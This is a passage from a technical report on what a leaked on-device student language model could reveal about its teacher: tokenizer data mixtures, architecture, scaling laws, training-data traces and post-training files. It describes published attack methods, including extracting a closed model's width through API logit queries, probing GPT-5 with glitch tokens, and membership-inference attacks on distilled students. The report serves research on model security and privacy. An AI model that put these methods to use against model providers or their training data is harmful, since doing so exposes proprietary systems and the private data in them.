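| Claude 1 and 2 | 38.8 | 57.5 | 3.7 |
| Gemma (first version) | 45.7 | 25.9 | 28.4 |

The language estimates fit public information well where it exists. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's training data to keep only English text, and the method's estimate for the tokenizer's training data was 99% English. Meta listed 20 languages for the Wikipedia part of the first LLaMA's data, and those languages and code together made up about 96% of the estimate for its tokenizer.

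OpenAI had presented GPT-4o as more multilingual than its predecessors, and the estimated share of non-English languages in the tokenizer's training data rose from about 3% to 39%, with French, Russian and Spanish at nearly 3% each. The estimate for Claude provided new information, because Anthropic had disclosed very little about these models. More than half of the tokenizer's training data appears to have been code and about 17% books. It contained almost no text in languages other than English, which may explain why Anthropic made a new tokenizer for Claude 3, which it advertised as better at those languages.

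The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer are copied from GPT-3.5's. Meta added 27,744 of its own, mainly to cover more languages, and only these are evidence about the text Meta chose. Someone who analysed the whole list without noticing the copy would have attributed OpenAI's data mixture to Meta. The same mistake is possible with a leaked student, so an observer should first check whether all or much of its tokenizer already exists elsewhere.

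### Whose training data it reflects

The method estimates what was in the tokenizer's training sample, which may differ from the model's training data. Developers have a reason to keep the two similar, because a tokenizer trained on the wrong text encodes the model's data inefficiently, but they don't always do so. Meta reported that about 4.5% of the first LLaMA's training data came from books and over 80% from web crawls. Hayase and colleagues estimated 23% books and 11% web pages for its tokenizer, so treating the tokenizer's mixture as the model's would have overestimated the share of books by a factor of five. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture, mainly books, because books have a more standard vocabulary.

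When a student's tokenizer doesn't match its own training data, it may reflect the teacher's instead. Google described the first Gemma's training data as primarily English, yet over a quarter of the text used to train its tokenizer appears to have been in other languages. The vocabulary came from Gemini's tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues think Google probably cut off the end of the list, in which case their estimates also apply to Gemini's tokenizer. Gemma's tokenizer was therefore probably a better guide to Gemini's languages than Gemma's own training data was. The estimates may not apply to Gemma 3's larger vocabulary, but that tokenizer file is public, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

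A tokenizer is also older than the models that use it. If a company reuses one for several years, the mixture reflects what its developers planned for when they built the tokenizer, and the newest teacher may have trained on quite a different mixture.

The method can't show which documents were in the sample. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, argue that merge order reveals a sample's rough composition but adds little to a test for a particular dataset. They consider rare tokens more useful for that test, because a common string would have become a token with or without the dataset.

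### What a leaked tokenizer would add

Many teachers' tokenizers are already public, which limits how much a device model can newly reveal about them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an openly available tokenizer that extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. If a device model contained the same tokenizer, an observer would learn something about the model's lineage but nothing new about the teacher's tokenizer. Gemini Nano 4's tokenizer is also unlikely to reveal anything new, since Gemma 4's is public.

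For Core Advanced, someone who already accepts Simon's result would learn little more about the vocabulary from a leaked tokenizer file.

The file could still contain special tokens that a developer added by hand, which wouldn't show up in token counts on ordinary text. OpenAI's public tokenizer, for example, includes tokens for the chat format of its open models, which separates reasoning, tool calls and final answers. Similar entries in a leaked file could point to features the company hasn't announced, though some of the entries may exist only for the student.

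A leak would reveal much more if the teacher's tokenizer were secret, as Claude 3's was when Hayase and colleagues did their study. Customers of such a model may be able to see how many tokens their queries use and compare the counts with those from known tokenizers, but they would struggle to reconstruct a vocabulary that matched none of them. If the student had an exact copy of the tokenizer, an observer could read the entire vocabulary and, if its order survived, make a good estimate of how much code and how much of each major language the developer had planned for.

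## Inferring the teacher's architecture and size

Developers can copy a tokenizer unchanged into a model of any size, but they have to redesign much of the network to fit a phone. An observer with a leaked student can describe its architecture in full but can't easily tell which features the teacher shares.

### What the file shows

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, which an observer can count in the file. The shapes of the weight tables give the model's width, the number of values that represent each token between layers. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 400 million weights for the main token table of E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model. Dividing by the 262,144 entries in the vocabulary gives a width of roughly 1,500. The exact width is 1,536 (jianyuh, *Gemma 4*, 2026).

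The file and its configuration also show the attention pattern, which is how much of the earlier text each layer can use. Layers with global attention can use all of it, while layers with local attention use only the most recent part, which saves memory. They also show whether the model is dense, meaning that it uses the same layer weights for every token, or a mixture of experts. The number format shows how far the developer has compressed the weights. Google's version of E2B for phones stores them in a mix of 2-bit and 4-bit numbers, which cuts the memory they need from 4.6 GB to 0.8 GB.

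Some of these features reflect the design team's habits, and a larger model from the same team probably has them too. Others exist because phones have little memory. The Gemma 4 family helps separate the two, because Google has published models of several sizes. This table combines figures from Google DeepMind and jianyuh with those Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, read from the configuration files. The last column is a judgement.

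| Feature | E2B (for phones) | 26B-A4B | 31B | Kind of feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 262,144 | 262,144 | 262,144 | Family habit |
| Rescaling of values (normalisation) | Before and after each step | Same | Same | Family habit |
| Local layers per global layer | 4 | 5 | 5 | Family habit, with small changes |
| Layers | 35 | 30 | 60 | Specific to the model |
| Width | 1,536 | About 2,800 | 5,376 | Specific to the model |
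| Experts | None | 128, of which 8 run per token, plus 1 shared | None | Specific to the model |
| Separate token table for each layer | Yes | No | No | Device choice |
| Layers that share stored attention data | 20 of 35 | None | None | Device choice |
| Image encoder | 150 million weights | 550 million | 550 million | Scaled down for the device |
| Audio encoder | 305 million weights | None | None | Device choice |

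The separate token tables are the clearest example of a design choice made for devices. They give each layer its own 256 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In E2B, they contain 262,144 × 256 × 35, or about 2.3 billion, weights, nearly half of the model's total. The model looks up only the rows for the tokens in the text, so, as jianyuh explains, a phone can keep the tables in flash storage instead of its scarcer working memory. A server has less need for this, and Google left the tables out of the larger models.

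### Predicting the larger Gemma models from the smallest

If Google had kept the two larger models in the table secret and E2B had leaked, an observer could have correctly predicted the larger models' vocabulary and normalisation, and come close on their attention pattern. Most of the observer's other predictions would have been wrong. 26B-A4B has about five times as many weights as E2B but five fewer layers, so anyone who assumed that a bigger model has more layers would have been mistaken. The observer would also have had no reason to expect 128 experts.

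Another Gemma 4 model, with 12 billion parameters, has no separate encoders for images and sound. Google DeepMind removed them and fed image patches into the language model through a single table of 35 million weights. An observer who had seen E2B's encoders would have wrongly expected this model to have them too.

A model family's architecture also changes between generations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says the developers raised the share of local attention layers after Gemma 2 because memory use grew too quickly on long texts. Raschka found that the larger Gemma 4 models have the same five-to-one pattern as Gemma 3. So the pattern is better evidence about a teacher from the same period than about an older or newer one.

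The teacher of a Gemma model may not be a Gemma model. Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4's pre-training as similar to that of Gemma 3, which used distillation, so Gemma 4 probably had a teacher too. If that teacher was a Gemini model, the observer can be fairly sure of its tokenizer, because Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 uses Gemini's. But the observer can't conclude that the teacher is dense because E2B is, since Gemini 3 Pro is a mixture of experts, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*.

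Structure carries over much better between two models for the same kind of device. In May 2025, *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (Gonzalez and Shivanna, 2025) said that this open model shared an architecture with the next generation of Gemini Nano. Google had developed the architecture with the phone-chip makers Qualcomm and MediaTek and with Samsung's chip division. Studying Gemma 3n could therefore reveal a lot about the structure of the closed Gemini Nano, but that is also a small model for phones. The announcement gives no reason to think that Google's server models have the same design.

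Gemma 3n also includes an exception to the rule that a small model doesn't contain the structure of a larger one. Its 4-billion-parameter version contains a complete 2-billion-parameter model that can run separately. If a developer cut a student out of its teacher in a similar way, any dimensions the student kept would be direct evidence about the teacher. But an observer would first need evidence that the developer had done this.

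### Apple's models

Apple's 2026 models are a harder test because they have very different structures despite their common foundation. Core is a dense model with 3 billion parameters, while Core Advanced uses only 1 to 4 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time.

Apple attributes Core Advanced's unusual design to the hardware. The full model is too large for a device's working memory, so it stays in flash storage. An ordinary mixture of experts chooses new experts for each token, and flash storage is too slow for that. Core Advanced instead chooses a set of experts for the whole prompt, loads them into memory, and occasionally changes them while it generates text. A large share of its weights always stays in memory to reduce loading.

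The main server model, AFM 3 Cloud, uses a different mixture-of-experts design, which Apple introduced in 2025 and calls Parallel-Track. An observer who had only Core would probably have guessed that the server model was dense. One who had Core Advanced would have guessed correctly that it had experts, but Core Advanced chooses its experts in a way that solves a storage problem Apple's servers don't have. The previous generation was also split, with a device model of about 3 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts server model (Apple, 2025).

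The structure of Apple's device models reveals even less about Gemini than about Apple's own servers. Apple has confirmed only that it refined these models using Gemini's outputs, and training on a teacher's outputs doesn't determine how many layers the student has. Core Advanced's design also comes from Apple's own research. A leak would show its exact width and number of layers and experts, which Apple left out of its announcement, but these details would reflect Apple's engineering.

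Structure could still help to settle where the common foundation came from. Gemma normalises values both before and after each step, which Raschka calls unusual. If Core did the same and shared several dimensions with a Google model, it would be more likely that Apple had started from Google's weights. This evidence would be far from conclusive, because Google publishes Gemma's design and anyone can copy it.

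A teacher from the same company and generation as the student probably has the same tokenizer and a similar basic layer, including roughly the same attention pattern. The student gives little or no basis for predicting the teacher's number of layers, its width or whether it has experts. If the teacher comes from another company, even the basic layer may differ.

### The distillation scaling law

An observer who can't see a teacher's size in the student's structure also can't infer it well from the student's quality, even though a larger teacher should presumably produce a better student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that show why.

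Busbridge and colleagues measured each model's average loss at predicting the next token in text it hadn't seen (lower is better). In one set of experiments, they trained students of four sizes, from 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters. The teachers varied in both size and amount of training data, so some were large and briefly trained while others were small and had seen much more text. For a given student, the student's loss followed a smooth curve when plotted against the teacher's loss. Among teachers with the same loss, size made no further difference to the student's loss.

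They summarised this and their other experiments in a formula for the student's loss:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's number of parameters and D_S is the number of tokens in its distillation data. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by training on the same amount of ordinary text without a teacher. The other letters are constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results. The teacher's parameters and training tokens don't appear in the formula and affect the student only by changing L_T.

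The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, but only for a fairly narrow kind of distillation. All the models trained on English web text and had at most 12.6 billion parameters, and the students learned only from the teacher's full probabilities. The formula also covers only average loss, and two teachers with the same average could be good at different things. A larger one might know more obscure facts, for example, and its student might learn some of them. That could give an observer a hint about the teacher's size, but the effect would be hard to distinguish from that of different training data.

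### Two teachers with the same loss

Very different models can have the same loss, because a developer can make up for a smaller model by training it on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the trade-off with a formula that is now standard:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows.

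With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of

$$1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.937$$

and a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 2.7 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of

$$1.69 + 0.111 + 0.136 \approx 1.937$$

If the distillation law holds, these two teachers would produce equally good students, so the students' loss couldn't show which teacher was more than twice the size of the other.

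These numbers are only illustrative. The first model is real (it is Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their theory), but the second is invented. The constants also come from models with at most about 16 billion parameters, trained on one company's data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fit the original results badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. They estimated new ones, which change the amount of data the smaller model needs:

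| Model | Loss with the published constants | Loss with the new constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 30 billion parameters, 2.7 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.986 |
| 30 billion parameters, 5 trillion tokens | 1.916 | 1.974 |

With the new constants, the first two models differ by 0.6%, which is less than the typical error of the distillation law, and they match exactly at about 5 trillion tokens. The argument doesn't depend on which constants are right.

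An observer could choose among the model sizes that fit the same loss by assuming that the developer used its computing budget as efficiently as possible. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply that this takes about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio changes with the budget only if α and β differ, and in the new fit they are nearly equal. With the ratio nearly constant, each loss would correspond to one model size.

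But developers often train on far more data than that, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 13 trillion tokens, or about 480 per parameter. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, that model has the same predicted loss as an 84-billion-parameter model trained at the efficient ratio, so anyone who assumed that ratio would have overestimated its size by a factor of three.

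A known loss does set a minimum size. According to the new constants, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters couldn't reach a loss of 1.974 with any amount of data. The formula gives no maximum, because a larger model could reach the same loss with less training. The minimum applies only to models with similar data and design, since better data could let a smaller model reach the same loss.

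The observer also doesn't know the teacher's loss and can't reliably infer it from the student's. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving a teacher eventually made its students worse, because a weak student imitates a much stronger model poorly. A mediocre student could therefore have had a mediocre teacher or an excellent one. In some of their experiments, the student outperformed its teacher.

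### Measuring a closed model's width through its API

Customers of a closed model have sometimes been able to learn more about its structure than they could from a leaked student. In 2024, two groups found they could measure the width of closed models through the API, the interface that lets customers' software send queries.

The method relies on the last step of the network, which turns the final layer's values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens. If the final layer produces the values a and b, the scores might be a, b and a + b. The third score is the sum of the first two whatever the prompt, so the three scores can vary in only two independent ways. Someone who collected enough lists of scores could therefore infer that the width was 2. The same reasoning applies to real models, because their vocabularies are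 much larger than their widths. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on an open model with a width of 2,048 and found that new lists stopped adding independent variation after about 2,048 of them.

The APIs didn't return full lists of scores, but some returned probabilities for the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the full lists by combining the results of many queries. They found widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 1,536 for three older OpenAI models (ada, babbage and babbage-002), for no more than $2 each, and OpenAI confirmed that all three were exact. They also measured two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800, but withheld the results at OpenAI's request. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta,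 2024) independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

Width is a useful clue to the size of a dense model, but not of a mixture of experts. The sizes of the token tables in Gemma 4's E4B and 26B-A4B suggest widths of about 2,600 and 2,800, yet 26B-A4B has roughly three times as many parameters in total. Since Gemini 3 Pro is a mixture of experts, its size would be very uncertain even if its width were known exactly.

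Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The defences they had suggested included stopping customers from adjusting scores and seeing probabilities in the same query, and adding random values to the final layer so that the model would look wider than it is. Finlayson and colleagues saw some value in leaving the information available, because customers could use it to check whether a provider had changed a model without telling them.

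Running the same test on a leaked student would reveal only the student's width, which the observer could already read from the file. A student with a width of 1,536 can vary its scores in at most 1,536 independent ways, however wide its teacher was. This is true even with soft distillation, where the teacher's width affects the full lists of probabilities that the student trains on.

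## Finding traces of the teacher's training data

A leaked student reveals little about its teacher's size, but it may contain traces of the teacher's training text. The clearest public case of released weights exposing a closed model's training data is gpt-oss, a pair of language models OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2025. That September, a researcher used them to show that the training data of GPT-5, then OpenAI's closed flagship, included phrases typical of Chinese adult and gambling websites.

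### Rare tokens in gpt-oss and GPT-5

The method depends on a quirk of the tokenizer that both models use. Its vocabulary of about 200,000 entries includes a lot of web spam, such as a whole Chinese phrase meaning "watch explicit videos for free" stored as a single token. A model receives only the token's number, not its characters. If the phrase wasn't in the model's training data, the model couldn't learn what the number stands for, and it usually answers questions about the phrase with nonsense. Researchers call such tokens glitch tokens. A correct answer about the phrase is therefore good evidence that it appeared in the training data at least once.

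To find candidates, the researcher took the table in gpt-oss that holds one row of numbers for each token and calculated each row's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). About 936 rows had norms near 2. Nearly all of them belonged to reserved tokens and to bytes that ordinary text rarely or never contains, so they had probably never come up in training. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, so a row that training never uses would drift towards zero. Words common in reasoning and code, such as "accordingly" and "code", had norms of about 245. Oddly, many rare Chinese spam phrases had norms around 200.

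The researcher took the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest norms and asked GPT-5, its Mini and Nano versions, and both gpt-oss models to translate each token and name its language, four times per model. They also asked Claude 4 as a control. It has a different tokenizer, so these phrases aren't glitch tokens for it, and it always answered correctly. The questions were therefore not too hard for a model that could read the characters.

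Of the 49 tokens listed in the published results, GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 and wrong all four times for 19. It is hard to guess the translation of an unknown phrase four times in a row, so GPT-5 had almost certainly seen some of these phrases in training.

The answers don't show where GPT-5 saw the phrases. The researcher found a rank correlation of 0.448 between a token's number of search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the number of correct answers (1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated). GitHub hosts some spam, but it also hosts lists of phrases for moderation filters to block, so GPT-5 could have learned an obscene phrase from one of those lists. Phrases with many results on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too, so the correlation is only weak evidence about the source.

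One reader objected that many things affect a norm, and that drawing conclusions from norms requires experiments that vary one factor at a time. The weight-decay explanation also relies on assumptions about how OpenAI applied the decay and whether the model uses the same table for reading and writing tokens. Nor could the researcher fully explain why such rare phrases had large norms. These problems weaken the researcher's guesses about how OpenAI trained gpt-oss, such as the guess that training on code came last. They hardly affect the finding about GPT-5, because the researcher used the norms only to choose which tokens to ask about.

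gpt-oss is a relative of GPT-5, from the same company and with the same tokenizer, but nobody has shown that it is GPT-5's student. It was still a useful guide in one direction. The larger gpt-oss model translated 10 tokens correctly every time, and GPT-5 got all 10 right at least half the time. But GPT-5 also got more than a third of the tokens that the gpt-oss model always got wrong right at least half the time. An observer could reasonably infer that GPT-5 had seen what gpt-oss had seen, but not that it had missed what gpt-oss had missed.

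The gpt-oss weights revealed little extra. The tokenizer was already public, so anyone patient enough could have asked GPT-5 about every Chinese token in it, and the weights only shortened the search. They would matter more if the teacher's tokenizer were secret and the student had a copy, because an observer would then need the student's file to know which tokens to ask about.

### Membership inference

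Most text is much harder to test than a glitch token, because a language model can predict ordinary sentences fairly well without having been trained on them. Membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in a model's training data, therefore has to distinguish training text from text that is just easy to predict.

The simplest test measures the model's loss on the text, since models tend to predict their own training text slightly better. But any model would have a low loss on the words of "Happy Birthday". Stronger tests therefore use reference models, which the observer trains on similar data. In the likelihood ratio attack, one of the strongest, half of the reference models train on the text in question and half don't. The observer measures the loss of each model on the text, fits one bell curve to each half, and calculates which curve better explains the loss s of the target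 model:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{text in training data})}{p(s \mid \text{text not in training data})}$$

Suppose the models that trained on the text have an average loss of 2.0 and the others 2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.1, the ratio is about 2.7, which means this loss is 2.7 times as likely if the target trained on the text as if it didn't. An observer who started at even odds would now be 73% confident that the target trained on it.

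Researchers usually report the AUC of such a test, which is the probability that a text from the training data scores higher than a text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### How the information passes through a student

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that this can work even on a student that never saw the teacher's data. They trained a teacher on one set of examples, used it to assign probabilities to a separate set, and trained a student only on those probabilities.

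In one case, the example was a photograph of a red parrot. Training on it made the teacher give a slightly higher probability of "bird" to other pictures with similar red colours, even if they showed something else. The student then learned these probabilities. Jagielski and colleagues used predictions for ten other pictures, only two of them of birds, to tell whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training data. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

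Distillation somewhat protected the average example but did little for others. For 5% of the photographs, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points when the researchers attacked the student instead of the teacher. The examples most exposed in the teacher also tended to be the most exposed in the student. The student leaked more if its training images included near-copies of the teacher's. This is likely to matter for language models, since a company may train its teacher and student on many of the same web pages.

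The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The models were so small (one image network trains in under 15 seconds) that the researchers could train about 100 reference models per attack. Their strongest attack also repeated the whole distillation for each reference model, which requires knowing what the student trained on.

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues ran similar tests on language models in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025). They fine-tuned teachers from three model families on 5,500 private instructions and answers, then used 5,500 different instructions and answers to distill the teachers into smaller students. They tried six distillation methods and seven attacks, and every distillation method leaked some information about the teacher's private data.

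With the attack that worked best on most of the students, the largest GPT-2 student's AUC averaged 69% of its teacher's, and the largest OPT student's averaged 71%. These percentages overstate the leak because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The GPT-2 teacher's AUC was 0.98, so the student's was about 0.68. The attack therefore kept about 37% of its advantage over guessing when used on the student. The same calculation gives about 40% for OPT.

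An observer who wants to avoid false alarms would learn even less. The attacks on the largest GPT-2 student correctly flagged an average of only 7.4% of texts in the private data at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of texts outside it. If half of the texts an observer tested were in the private data, a flag would raise the probability that a particular text was among them from 50% to about 60%.

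Smaller students leaked less, with the average AUC falling from 0.61 for a GPT-2 student with 774 million parameters to 0.58 for one with 124 million. Hard distillation leaked more than most other methods at strict thresholds. Zhang and colleagues think this was because the teacher sometimes repeated its private data in its answers, and the student then trained directly on that text.

### Passages that the student memorised

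An observer can also give the student the start of a passage and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A match can be stronger evidence than a membership score, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce 50 tokens of distinctive text by chance.

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages by soft distillation. They also trained a baseline model, the same size as the student, without a teacher. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of every passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model's most likely continuation matched the next 50 exactly.

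These are the percentages of passages that each model memorised, including results for other model families and data:

| Models and data | Teacher | Baseline without a teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web text | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Pythia, Wikipedia | 1.75 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| OLMo-2, web text | 8.90 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-3, web text | 3.45 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, pre-training data | 1.57 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

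The student memorised less than half as much as the baseline in every case. Borkar and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary training pushes a small model to give a high probability to whatever token came next, even in a passage it can't predict well. With soft distillation, the student can remain uncertain about such passages.

Almost all the text the student memorised was easy to memorise. In the main experiment, both the teacher and the baseline had also memorised 676 of the student's 706 memorised passages. These passages compress well, which suggests they are repetitive or formulaic, and competitors are unlikely to learn much from them. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the baseline hadn't, and the student memorised only 18 of these.

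Hard distillation gave the same overall rate, 0.07%, but the student memorised 50 of the passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline hadn't. That is nearly three times as many as with soft distillation, though still a tiny share of what the teacher had memorised. Hard distillation therefore passes on more of the teacher's rare memorised text, even though soft distillation gives the student more information about the teacher's probabilities. Borkar and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier work on translation models, in which students trained by hard distillation typically inherited what their teachers had memorised.

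In these experiments, unlike Zhang and colleagues', the teacher and student trained on the same passages, and in soft distillation the student received the original text as input. A memorised passage is therefore direct evidence about the student's data, but it is evidence about the teacher's data only if the observer has reason to think the developer used the passage for both.

The teacher and student also came from the same model family in each experiment. Borkar and colleagues trained baselines from different families on identical data and found no overlap between the passages that Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 memorised. If Apple's device models have a different design from Gemini's, an observer shouldn't expect them to have memorised the same passages, even where the training data overlaps.

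### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, which Google also used for Gemma 2, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies training targets for them. Some developers also show the teacher a correct reference answer that the student never sees, which might seem to keep that answer private.

Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, found that it doesn't. Their attack takes a question with its reference answer and tests whether the developer used that pair to train the student. The researchers have the student write eight answers to the question. For each token in these answers, they compare the student's log probability with the highest one among eight reference models that didn't train on the pair:

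$$d_t = \log P_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \max_{k}\,\log P_{R_k}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y is the student's answer and R_k is a reference model. A positive gap means the student assigns the token a higher probability than any of the reference models do. In one of the maths experiments, only 7% of tokens had a positive gap, so an average over all tokens would have hidden the signal. The attack therefore counts positive gaps in full and gives negative ones a small weight.

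Lu and colleagues tested their attack on 15 students, covering maths, medical questions and programming. Its average AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each student. When they set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of the unused pairs, the attack correctly flagged an average of 47% of the pairs the developer had used. Its AUCs were 0.83 to 0.84 on the three students that started from Gemma 4 E2B, the base of Gemini Nano 4 Fast.

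To carry out the attack, the observer must already have the question and its reference answer, and must know the student's starting model, its teacher and the training setup. They also need similar data to train the reference models. Some of these conditions can be relaxed. The AUC was between 0.66 and 0.85 without access to probabilities, and between 0.72 and 0.88 when Lu and colleagues trained the reference models for maths on a different public dataset.

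Someone with a leaked device model would have its output probabilities, and for Gemini Nano 4 they could download the starting model. But they couldn't use an unreleased Gemini teacher to train the reference models, and a substitute would probably make the comparison less accurate. Even a successful attack would identify only examples used for distillation, which is closer to recovering fine-tuning data than to recovering the teacher's pre-training data.

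### Frontier models and web-scale data

Membership inference gets much harder when the training set is a large part of the web. Zhang and colleagues' teachers were fine-tuned on only 5,500 records, and the attacks identified these easily even before distillation. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests how well the likelihood ratio attack works on pre-training data. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million documents each, and used 128 reference models per attack.

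When each model went through its data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.55 for the largest model. The researchers attacked these models directly and knew their exact architecture, data source and training method. If a student kept 40% of the advantage over guessing, as Zhang and colleagues' OPT student did, an AUC of 0.70 for the teacher would fall to 0.58 for the student, and 0.55 would fall to 0.52. This estimate is rough because nobody knows whether the 40% would hold at that scale, but it suggests that an observer would learn almost nothing about any single web page.

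The observer is worse off in practice, because training even one reference model to match a frontier teacher would cost as much as training the teacher did, and the observer doesn't know the teacher's design or data. Published results for cheaper attacks can be misleading. Hayes and colleagues point out that several studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 by comparing text from before a model's cutoff date with text from after it, so the attacks may only have detected that the newer text was different. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses a fairer test, which compares versions of the same Wikipedia articles from before and after the cutoff.

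Repeated text is easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Developers often repeat text they consider high quality, so a popular reference work may be easier to detect than an obscure web page.

An observer could also test a whole collection instead of a single document. Suppose they want to know whether a teacher trained on a particular news site, and the attack on the student has an AUC of only 0.52. With 5,000 articles from the site and 5,000 comparable ones that neither model has seen, the difference between the average scores would be about 3.5 times its standard error, assuming the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. That would be fairly convincing, but it is hard to find comparable articles that the models definitely haven't seen. If the observer uses articles from after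 the cutoff date, the test has the same flaw that Hayes and colleagues criticised.

A positive result would also not show whether the teacher or the student trained on the site. In most of these experiments, the researchers controlled both datasets, so they knew that a trace in the student came from the teacher. A real device model has its own pre-training data, which may include documents that its teacher never saw.

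A distinctive memorised passage is therefore probably the best evidence about web-scale data that an observer can get from a leaked student, though such passages are rare. The observer could give the teacher the same opening and see whether it continues in the same way. If it does, that confirms the lead found in the student, much as happened with gpt-oss and GPT-5. If it doesn't, the teacher may never have seen the passage, or its provider may have trained it not to recite text. A membership test could still be positive even if the observer finds no memorised passage, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two.

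### Asking an AI model to read the weights

Frontier AI models can now examine another network's weights directly, which might eventually give observers a different way to identify training data. In November 2026, Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models, each with about 7.1 million weights (*Same Fix, Different Weights*, 2026). One had trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters and one on English. Claude could analyse the numbers but not run the models, and Kundu had removed the parts that link the weights to particular characters.

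Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, so it was right only for the five on the English model. It noticed a relevant clue, that the Python model appeared to distinguish far more characters than the others, but still concluded that the text was English. The study Kundu was replicating had reported six correct answers out of six from GPT-6 Astra, using different networks and only two attempts for each.

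Someone with a leaked device model wouldn't need this method to identify the main languages, because they could run the model or read its tokenizer. The method would be useful if an AI model could name particular datasets from the weights, but Kundu's results give little reason to expect that yet. Claude was much better at describing how the networks worked, and in all 15 runs it found the component that copies repeated text.

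## Recovering the post-training and safety recipe

Pre-training data leaves only faint traces in a student, but the device package contains some of the results of post-training as ordinary files, including the chat template, feature-specific prompts, adapters and safety models. An observer can recover more from the weights, sometimes including near-copies of training examples. Most of this describes the student, though, and safety behaviour in particular can differ a lot between teacher and student.

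### Templates, prompts and adapters

An observer can usually read the chat template, because the software needs it to run the model. The template shows which speakers the developer taught the model to distinguish, and it may include markers for reasoning or for calls to other software. If the teacher uses the same template, the observer also learns the format in which the teacher receives conversations. But the teacher's template can differ from the student's. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran some distillations in which only one of the two models used a chat template, and the students still learned.

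The prompts show what the company wants from its small model. Petrovic found Chrome's scam-detection prompt in a configuration file. It instructs Gemini Nano to name the brand a web page represents and to summarise the page's intent in one sentence without leaking personal data. The output must follow a fixed format that other software can read. Google says Chrome then sends this information to Safe Browsing, its online service for spotting dangerous sites, which gives the final verdict. The prompt therefore reveals how Google divides the work between the device and its servers, but nothing about how it trained Nano or its teacher.

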